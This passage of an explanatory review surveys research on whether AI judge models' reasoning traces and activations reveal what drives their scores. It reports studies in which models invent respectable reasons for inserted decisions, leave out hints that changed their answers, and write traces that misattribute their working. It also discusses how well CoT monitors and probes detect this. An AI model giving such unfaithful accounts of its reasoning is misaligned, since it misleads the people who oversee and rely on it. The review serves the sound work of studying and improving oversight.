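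Such coincidences are probably more common here than in ordinary arithmetic. The problems use only the numbers 0 to 22 and start again from 0 after 22, so a model that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time. The 31.6% is therefore a poor estimate for real judge models, which are also far larger. The trend is more informative than the figure itself. A correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace as the problems moved beyond the training range, even though these models were trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything.

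An invalid trace can still help a model. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which the first tenth of the sentences was a scrambled block of tokens. None of its traces passed the check, but it solved 60% of the 23-operation problems, about as many as the model trained on clean traces (58%). A model that wrote no trace solved 18%. The rest of each scrambled trace was intact, which probably explains much of the benefit. Puduppully and colleagues point out that their experiments do not measure faithfulness, and that a model may have done useful computation internally even when its written steps were wrong.

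### Editing and cutting the trace

To test how much a reasoning trace influences the answer, researchers change the trace and keep everything else the same. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied widely by task.

This test may record low influence simply because the question was easy, since a model that can answer without a trace will keep its answer when the trace disappears. The title of a replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, hints at this weakness. According to the replication's summary of the 2023 work, a model with 13 billion parameters depended more on its trace than smaller and larger models from the same family did.

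Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a thought into the reasoning trace instead of removing one. They asked DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then started the model's trace with a decision to leave that item out, for either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name) or an extreme one (the model hated humans). They ran each combination of list, model and condition 100 times, for a total of 45,000 generations.

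The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. An answer counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Lists with the item, no insertion | Lists with the item, extreme reason | Lists with the item, plausible reason | Disclosure, extreme reason | Disclosure, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
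| Qwen3 235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The paper's text gives drops of 73 to 92 points, but its table shows a drop of only 56 points for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons. Either way, the effect is very large and shows that text in a trace can steer an answer. But the inserted thought was practically an order, and an ordinary reasoning step may have much less influence.

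When the models did not disclose the inserted reason, they usually made up a respectable one, such as a preference for scientists who worked mainly in the 20th century. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the number of follow-up questions equals the number of runs with an insertion, so some questions apparently concerned items that were in the list. If those runs never counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate would rise from 35% to about 63% when counting only the lists that left the item out. This correction hardly changes the results for extreme reasons. A reviewer who asks a verification system afterwards why it gave a score should therefore treat the reply as weak evidence and read the original trace if possible.

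Deleting a trace also can't show what happens when the trace and the source disagree. This matters if a system stores its traces and the zelmorin leaflet later changes. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models write a trace from one version of a text and then answer from another version in which a fact had been changed, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. In one setup, the model continued from its stored trace. In the other, a new request contained the trace as ordinary text, followed by the current evidence.

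On one question set, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24% of the conflicts when it continued from the trace and in 78% when it got a new request. Deleting the trace lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points in both setups, so a deletion test would have found no difference between them. The gap between setups was at least 30 points for all three models compared this way. The model resolved most conflicts correctly when it reasoned again from the current evidence, but not when it was told to verify the old trace.

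Li, Shi and Li also found that, for two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of a trace gave almost the same accuracy as keeping the whole trace. So a trace can influence an answer mainly through its stated conclusion. A test that edits the whole trace can't show whether the conclusion or the reasons influenced the answer.

### Answers that come before the reasons

Cutting a trace at different points can show when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their traces and made them answer immediately. They also used probes to predict the final answer from the models' activations. In a third method, Gemini 2.5 Flash read only the text of the partial trace and named the answer the trace had reached, or replied that it could not tell.

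On general knowledge questions, the forced answers and the probes matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. The researchers call this performative reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

They summarised the difference by comparing how fast the probes and the reader improved over the trace, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.42 on general knowledge and 0.01 on science. The values for GPT-OSS-120B were closer together, at 0.44 and 0.23. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on general knowledge and 30% on science, with similar accuracy.

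Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which tested nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a trace, they used the model's activations to estimate how likely it was to give the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

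The researchers recorded about 168,000 mismatches. In 58% of them, the trace continued while the probability hardly changed. They interpret this as the model continuing to write after it has settled. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut a trace at one of these steps than when they cut it at a random step.

The exact percentages depend on debatable choices. A probability just above 0.3 is weak commitment, although results were stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong answer. The 58% may also include steps where the probability stayed low after the answer had appeared in the text, since the main definition requires only a mismatch and a stable probability.

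On the science questions that both studies used, Li and colleagues' measures agreed on 70% to 81% of steps for every model, which fits the gradual improvement that Boppana and colleagues found. The studies seem to conflict on hard tasks because Li and colleagues found less agreement where traces improved accuracy more, but this correlation was moderate and depended heavily on one set of planning puzzles.

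When a model reaches its answer early in the trace, the reasons that follow can still be true, but they may not have contributed to the score. This is more likely when the task is a simple match, such as the dose of zelmorin, than when the trace has to combine several passages. An operator can test a particular case by cutting the trace early and asking for the score.

### Planted hints

Hint tests resemble the label swaps used on judges' short rationales. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* recounts that the feature affected the answers, but the traces did not mention it.

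In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Anthropic reports that the traces without a mention were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The procedure had four steps:

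1. Run the model on each of 498 questions without a hint.
2. Run it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 switches in which the hint was a piece of text. Claude Sonnet 4 read those traces and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7%. The rate was lowest for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, at 39.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, at 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so some switches may have been random, with no influence to disclose.

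*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found that the rates also depend on how the traces are checked. A second check of the same 10,276 traces first searched for key phrases, then had three language models vote on the remaining traces. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of the traces.

| Hint | Acknowledged according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged according to phrases and vote |
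|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase check and Claude Sonnet 4's judgments differ most for the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 traces, the phrase check found a mention but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the professor's opinion was not a reason for the answer. The reverse happened in two traces. For example, a trace might include the professor's view and a statement that the model will solve the problem independently, then end with the same wrong answer. A reviewer could see from this trace that the hint was there, but not that it changed the answer.

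The choice of check changes how the models rank, so a disclosure rate means little without the exact criterion used to measure it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the phrase check and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did the checking. People did not label a sample of the traces, so it is unclear which check is more accurate.

A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were prompted to choose one of four options, so a short answer would be unlikely to mention hints anyway. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who sees only the final answer misses most of this information, so access to the raw trace is important.

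### What an omitted hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. As with the label swaps, leaving out one influence doesn't make the stated reasons false, so a trace's failure to mention the hint doesn't by itself show that the trace is unfaithful.

The researchers first repeated the usual test on two small Llama 3 models and Gemma 3 4B. At least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful because they omitted a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then replaced those traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and about 60% in one. In those cases, the trace had influenced the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

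A second experiment separated two ways in which a hint can work. Let *p(x, c)* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has prompt *x* and trace *c*. Let *x_h* be the prompt with the hint and *c_h* the trace that the model wrote after reading it. The averages over many questions of these two differences are the direct and indirect effects:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

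indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 0.30, and using the new trace without the hint raises it to 0.40. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The results were less consistent for larger models. For Qwen3 32B, the indirect effect was negative when the hint was in metadata.

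This is good evidence that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. A reviewer of such a trace sees an argument that influenced the model's answer, and may find the flaw in it. But the experiment doesn't show that the argument is an honest account of the model's reasoning, because a trace that invented a case for the hinted answer would also raise that answer's probability. How easily a reviewer could find the flaw depends on how the hint affects the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) contrasts a glaring logical error with a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, and proposes restarting the trace from different points to distinguish them.

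Zaman and Srivastava also collected 128 traces per question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the model often had the hint available to report but left it out. More traces made little difference for any of the three small models when the hints were in metadata or visual markers. Someone who sees only one trace may be much less likely to see a mention of the professor. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time.

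The language model that looked for mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers used traces without any of the hint's wording to repeat the tests that altered the trace or the model, and their conclusions held.

Another objection to hint tests is that the hints are too easy. A response to the 2025 study, posted on the forum LessWrong under *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, notes that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. A plan with many dependent steps would be much harder to carry out that way.

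METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by studying what a trace reveals when a model needs it as a scratchpad for difficult work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the models could not solve without writing out steps.

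On the hard clues, the researchers examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This standard is looser than the one in the earlier hint tests. Under the stricter standard, which requires the trace to state that the model used the clue, the models were often unfaithful even on hard clues. One of METR's examples is the clue "7 + 8 * 2". An imagined trace shows every step, multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, but falsely attributes the numbers to a dream.

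METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue, and about 99% even for the simplest clues. It correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. Even at these rates, most flags would be wrong if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of them and about 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

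The result seems to generalise. An earlier study had tested only Gemini models, but *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found the same effect of difficulty in recent frontier models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a language model detects more when it can read another model's trace, and more still when it can also read the traces from that model's replies to follow-up questions. Hao and colleagues instead scored the explanations the models gave, which may be less revealing than the traces behind them.

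Many of the worrying influences on judge models, though, are simple. A model can follow a newer date or an expert's false remark without working anything out, so these are among the easy hints that traces often omit. The success of METR's detector on easy clues may not carry over to judge models, because a model that copies the answer to a very hard mathematics problem leaves an obvious gap where the solution should be, while a judge model that follows an expert's remark about a dose of zelmorin can write a short, complete and convincing comparison with the leaflet. METR's findings give a reviewer more reason to rely on traces for claims that need many dependent steps, but much less for claims that the model could judge at a glance.

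### Numbered steps with cited inputs

Some systems could make traces easier to check by numbering the steps and giving the inputs for each. For the claim that an adult takes 35 mg of zelmorin in the first week, such a trace might be:

1. Adults start with 5 mg once daily. (Input: the leaflet's sentence on the starting dose)
2. A week has seven days. (Input: general knowledge)
3. Seven doses of 5 mg make 35 mg. (Inputs: steps 1 and 2)
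4. The leaflet supports the claim. (Input: step 3)

A program can confirm that the quoted sentence is in the leaflet, that no step refers to a later one, and that the multiplication is right. It can also find steps that nothing else uses. A person can then judge whether the listed inputs justify each step. This check would expose the manatee mistake, because the step would have to name the wrong quantity as its input. Outside formal proofs and artificial problems, a person usually still has to judge whether the inputs are sufficient. Experiments with reviewers are needed to test whether the layout helps people find errors.

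These checks show whether each step follows from the inputs it cites. They can't detect a relevant passage that no step cites. For example, if the leaflet says elsewhere that the dose rises to 10 mg on the fourth day, the total for the week is 55 mg and the claim is false, but every citation and calculation above would still pass.

Numbering also doesn't show that the model used the inputs it lists. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a way to measure this. They link each step of a trace to the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it, and then test how much the model's prediction of the step depends on the other earlier steps. In simplified form, the unexplained dependence is:

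log₂ [p(step | problem, all earlier steps) / p(step | problem, justifying steps)]

If the model gives a step a probability of 0.8 when it sees all the earlier steps and 0.4 when it sees only the justifying ones, the result is 1 bit. A result of zero means the other steps did not change the probability. Cited inputs could supply the links for this test, but only someone who can rerun the model and read its probabilities can run it.

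In the experiments, answers with more unexplained dependence had greater uncertainty but were not consistently more likely to be wrong. Because the measure includes the full problem text in both probabilities, it can reveal reliance on an uncited step but not the influence of a misleading note in the prompt.

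## Measurements inside the judge model

Everything that influences a judge model's verdict passes through its activations, including a misleading note that neither the rationale nor the trace mentions. Someone who runs the model can record these activations, or change them and see whether the verdict changes. Reviewers usually can't do either, so these measurements help them only if the system's operator makes them and shows the results next to the score. Nearly all the experiments so far used open-weight models.

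### Probing, patching and steering

At each token, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. Researchers often record the list at the last token before the verdict, because the model computes the verdict from that position.

Probing trains a small classifier on these recordings:

1. Run the judge on many cases for which people have supplied the right answer, and save one layer's activations.
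2. Fit weights that predict the right answer from the activations. The judge itself stays the same.
3. Measure the accuracy on cases left out of the fitting.

The usual probe has this form:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* has one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If *h* had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 1 and a constant of 0.3, the sum would be (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + 0.3 = 0.3, and the probe would output σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57.

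Activation patching needs two runs. An operator could score the claim about zelmorin's dose once with the real leaflet and once with a leaflet that gives 50 mg. The operator copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, then runs the remaining layers. If the verdict changes from "refuted" to "supported", the copied activation carried enough information to change it.

Steering adds a fixed direction *v* to an activation, with a strength α:

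h′ = h + αv

The direction could be the average difference between activations with and without a misleading note. A positive α mimics the note's effect, and a negative α counteracts it. Researchers can also remove a direction or switch off a component, which they call ablation.

The three methods provide evidence for different claims, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
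|---|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations | A probe can read it | A probe detects that the prompt contains an expert's objection |
| Changing the activations changes the verdict | Patching, steering or ablation | Adding the "objection" direction lowers the pregnancy score |
| The judge used the information for this verdict | An experiment that follows the information from the prompt to this verdict | The objection brought the score down to 0.35 in this run |

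A probe can find information in the activations that doesn't affect the score. For example, it could probably detect the leaflet's language even if the language made no difference to the score. Steering can change a score without showing what the original score depended on, because a strong enough push towards low scores will lower the score of almost any claim.

### Probes on judges that give wrong verdicts

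In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one. Their main experiment used 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families, including Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b. The judges compared pairs of answers from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better, often because it is longer or more polished.

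| Method of choosing an answer | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always pick the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe with one number per layer | 75.8% |
| Probe on the full activations | 84.6% |
| Probe on the full activations, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

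The verdicts were slightly worse than guessing, which would give 50%. Averaging over both answer orders made them even worse, because it removed a preference for one position that had partly hidden the preference for longer answers. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs.

The probe's 84.6% is only 4.7 points above the 79.9% from always picking the shorter answer, so a probe trained on these labels could have learned mostly that rule. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and trained the probe on the rest. It still reached 68.6%. With shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn, it reached 50.7%. The corrected probe scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones for all 50 judges.

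On a subset where length did not favour either answer, a probe had an accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 48.2% for the judge's verdicts. So the activations contain information about which answer is better, beyond its length. But without the surface features, the probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and unmeasured surface features may account for some of the rest.

The probe also had an advantage over the verdict because it was trained on human labels from the same benchmark. A probe trained on LLMBar did badly on another benchmark, and the researchers conclude that a user needs labelled cases that match the intended use. On a smaller set of tests, a probe trained on 256 labels averaged 63.4%, compared with 55.0% for the judge's verdicts and 72.4% for a judge retrained on the same labels. Retraining is therefore often the better use of the labels, although it changes the judge.

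The results on all eight benchmarks show where probes help. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the labels from only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe on the full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
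| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes helped most where length predicts the human label, and on RewardBench 2 length alone did better than the probe. Across the benchmarks, the accuracy of length alone correlated strongly with the gain from the smaller probe (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length is almost useless, the judges' verdicts were wrong nearly half the time and the probe did no better. In such cases the activations may not contain the right answer in a form that a probe can find.

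### The depth at which a verdict can change

Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed the activations of 41 of the judges. They ran each pair of answers in both orders, copied the activation just before the verdict from one run into the other, and repeated this at ten depths. For the median judge, the shallowest depth at which most verdicts changed was 58% of the way through the layers, or about layer 23 in a 40-layer model.

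They compared this with the depth at which the verdict becomes readable. They measured that depth with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a middle layer, as if the computation ended there. The lens first gave the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91, or about layer 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching could change the verdict at an earlier layer than the first one where the lens gave it. These figures are rough because each judge was tested on only 8 to 12 pairs per depth. They cover only the layers that compute one token, so they don't show whether the verdict is settled early in a judge's reasoning trace.

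Patching copies the whole activation, so a changed verdict doesn't show which information in it mattered. More selective changes gave clues about two biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the preference for a position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing one direction for length eliminated the preference for longer answers but didn't change agreement with human labels, so removing a known bias does not necessarily make a judge more accurate.

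Ranking components by their total direct contribution to the verdict takes less computation than switching them off, but it proved unreliable. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31, and about 82% of the effect that the researchers traced was indirect, passing through later components. An operator who shows a reviewer "the parts of the model responsible for this score" should therefore be able to say whether anyone tested those parts by intervention.

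Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a judge model's activations contain information about which answer is better, and that changing the activations changes the verdict. They explicitly do not claim that a judge used the information their probes detected. The depth at which a judge's verdict could be changed had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that judge.

### Judges that score one answer at a time

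The evidence for probes is weaker for scoring a single claim, which is what most verification systems do, than for comparing two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested judges on Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of 80 answers each in Indian languages that people had scored against a rubric, or list of criteria. The table shows correlations with the human scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

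| Test set | Judge's own score | Best single layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha, 50 judges | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha, 44 judges | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

The researchers had predicted that reading the activations would give no advantage when the judge sees only one answer. Such a judge can't prefer the longer of two answers, so the output stage has fewer ways to distort the verdict.

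The result only weakly supports that explanation, because the judges' own scores were also unrelated to the human ones. The judges may have been unable to grade these answers, or 80 answers may have been too few. A better test would use a task on which the judges' scores are at least moderately good. Mukherjee and Sitaram also cite a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues in which combining information from several layers did improve the scores of single answers. They suggest that reading the activations helps when the output stage causes the error, whatever kind of scoring the judge does.

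### Steering a biased score in both directions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied judges that score one answer from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made versions of each answer that kept the content but changed something irrelevant. There were seven types of change:

- a label naming a strong or weak model as the author
- the length of the answer
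- a note on what other reviewers thought
- academic citations
- tone
- a statement about how carefully someone had revised the answer
- the author's social identity

Seven judges scored the results. Negative changes lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop was 1.56 points, from a note saying that most reviewers disliked the answer. A note saying that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered the score, by about half a point, so a human reviewer can't assume that a flattering cue raises a score.

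The researchers then looked for these biases in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. They took pairs in which the changed answer's score had moved at least two points the expected way, and subtracted the original answer's activation from the changed answer's. They used several statistical methods to estimate a direction for each type of bias from these differences. Closely related methods gave almost the same direction, but two different families of methods agreed only partly, with a similarity between 0.55 and 0.65, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score close to 0.

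For three types of negative bias, Xu and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting the bias direction. Adding it to an unchanged answer's activation produced low scores like those for a biased answer. Subtracting it from a biased answer's activation brought the score nearly back to the original. At least 93% of the outputs remained valid scores, so the intervention didn't simply break the model.

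Two comparisons support the result. A random direction of the same size moved the scores at most a tenth as much as the direction for the bias being tested. The direction for another type of bias moved them 2 to 2.5 times less than the tested bias's own direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The directions are therefore partly specific to one bias and partly shared among biases.

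This is stronger evidence about a bias than a probe alone could give, because it shows that the direction can produce and undo the distortion. The researchers say the direction is sufficient for control but may not be how the judge normally arrives at a biased score. The result also does not show how much a cue lowered a particular score, because the researchers tuned α for each type of bias, so the amount subtracted did not depend on what the cue had contributed in each case.

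### Different formats, different verdicts

A verification system can prompt a judge for a number or for a label such as "supported", and the two may not match. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two similar descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5. When asked for a yes or no instead, it answered that they were not similar.

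The researchers looked for the source of such differences in five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The five tasks included grammar, sentence similarity and restaurant reviews. For each task, they paired a prompt that deserves a high rating with one that deserves a low rating, and estimated which connections between components cause the difference in the output. The set of these connections is called a circuit. They found one circuit for ratings and another for labels, and compared the two.

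Both circuits shared a group of components in the middle and later layers, which the paper calls the latent evaluator. Other components, mostly near the end of the model, appeared in only one circuit and seemed to turn the judgment into a number or a label. The rating circuits were small. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the high and low ratings.

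To test whether the shared components carry the judgment, the researchers copied those components' activations from a prompt that deserved five stars into a prompt whose answer should have been "no" or another negative label. In Qwen2.5 7B, this turned at least 99% of the verdicts positive on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. In the other four models, fewer than 10% of the verdicts changed in 11 of the 19 model-task pairs with results, and more than half changed in only two.

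Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the last stage, which uses the copied judgment in some models and formats but not in others. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead encode the judgment differently for each format. Steering along a single direction worked in cases where copying the whole pattern failed, which supports their explanation. But one stable judgment behind every format has been clearly demonstrated only for Qwen2.5 7B.

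The shared components are also used for tasks other than judging. Switching them off in Qwen2.5 7B lowered its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%. Switching off the same number of random components lowered it further, to about 20%, so the shared components matter less for knowledge than others do, but they still contribute to it. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off the shared components did more damage than switching off random ones.

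If a system reports 0.6 for a claim about zelmorin and "not supported" in another field, the contradiction may therefore come from the format rather than from two different readings of the leaflet. A reviewer can't tell which output is closer to the judgment inside the model. Feldhus and colleagues read that judgment directly from the shared components, without human labels. On small sets of preference data, their method did better than the model's written answer in four of five models. On star ratings, the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings remained better than their method.

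### Predicting a bad score before it appears

Probes may be more useful to a reviewer as warnings than as explanations. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor of whether a judge would score a changed answer at least one point below the original. Its input was how far an activation extends along their bias directions. The questions came from three benchmarks that they had not used for training.

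On unseen benchmarks, the predictor had an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for claim scores) of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the predictor reached 0.85. A more complicated predictor scored higher during development (0.93) but lower on the unseen benchmarks (0.75), probably because it had learned details of the training questions.

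The comparison with text probably overstates the benefit of activations, because the text-reading model had no training on the task. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. The test used new questions but the same seven types of change as in training, so it doesn't show that the predictor would detect an unfamiliar bias.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, predicted a different failure: a judge changing its preferred answer when the two answers swap places. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. Each judge wrote brief reasons and a confidence rating before its verdict, and a probe read the activation just before the verdict token. They ran the swapped order only to check which verdicts changed.

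| Judge | Verdicts that changed, JudgeBench | AUROC of the probe | AUROC without activations | AUROC on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The predictor without activations combined the stated confidence, the verdict's token scores, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice. A reviewer would have some of that information, and this predictor already worked fairly well for Qwen3 8B. The most encouraging result is in the last column, where probes trained on only 534 JudgeBench pairs still worked on 1,802 comparisons from another benchmark. They transferred better than the probes of human preference that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied, perhaps because sensitivity to order is more similar from one set of questions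 to another.

A prediction that a verdict will not change is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders agreed with the reference answer only 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdicts changed, the one from the original order agreed 47% to 51% of the time. An operator can find out for certain whether a verdict changes by running the judge again with the answers swapped. The probe would save that second run, but Shaik and colleagues did not test a threshold or measure the savings.

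Internal measurements can also predict whether an answer is correct. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, added a small network called Gnosis to three Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b without changing the models themselves. Gnosis uses the last layer's activations and the attention patterns over a whole answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on mathematics, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.82 on academic questions. Its expected calibration error ranged from 0.04 to 0.17.

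Gnosis usually judged answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but on gpt-oss-20b's mathematics answers, Gemini reached 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. These tests used models' own answers to questions, so an operator would need to retest the method on a judge that checks someone else's claim against a source.

### What a warning could tell a reviewer

In the zelmorin table, an extra column could flag the pregnancy score with "possible influence of other reviewers' opinions". How much attention this flag deserves depends on how often such influence occurs. Suppose it distorts 10% of scores, and the system flags 75% of those but also 25% of the sound ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.82 allows. Out of 1,000 scores, the system would flag 75 distorted ones and 225 sound ones, so only one flag in four would be correct. The other 25 distorted scores would go unflagged.

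Such a flag could still help a reviewer decide what to check first. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a related use, in which a system decides only the cases where its probe is confident and sends the rest to a person. On LLMBar, accuracy on the decided cases, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 82%. It was 43% when the system used the judge's verdicts and their margins instead. Most of this difference came from the probe's better answers, since the probe was right about 76% of the time when it decided every case. On JudgeBench, the probe's confidence was no more useful than the judge's.

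A flag means that the activation resembles those from past cases in which something went wrong. It doesn't explain the score next to it, because the resemblance may have another cause. The pregnancy claim might resemble the biased cases because its evidence is weak, not because another reviewer's opinion affected the judge. Even if the prompt contains such an opinion, the judge may have reached 0.35 from the leaflet alone.

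To investigate a flagged score, the operator can remove the suspicious note from the prompt and run the judge again, as in the label-swap experiments. Unlike the flag, this test shows how the note affected that particular score. The test works only if someone has identified what to remove, and the most practical use of an internal warning may be to help them find it.

A reviewer who relies on flags should also ask which judge model and labels the operator used to train the probe, and how many flags in a recent sample were correct. A new version of the judge may compute different activations, so a probe trained on the old version needs retesting.

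### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders could give a reviewer something more informative than a flag, because they describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The method works as follows:

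1. Record an activation from a middle or late layer of the model.
2. Have a copy of the model write a description of it.
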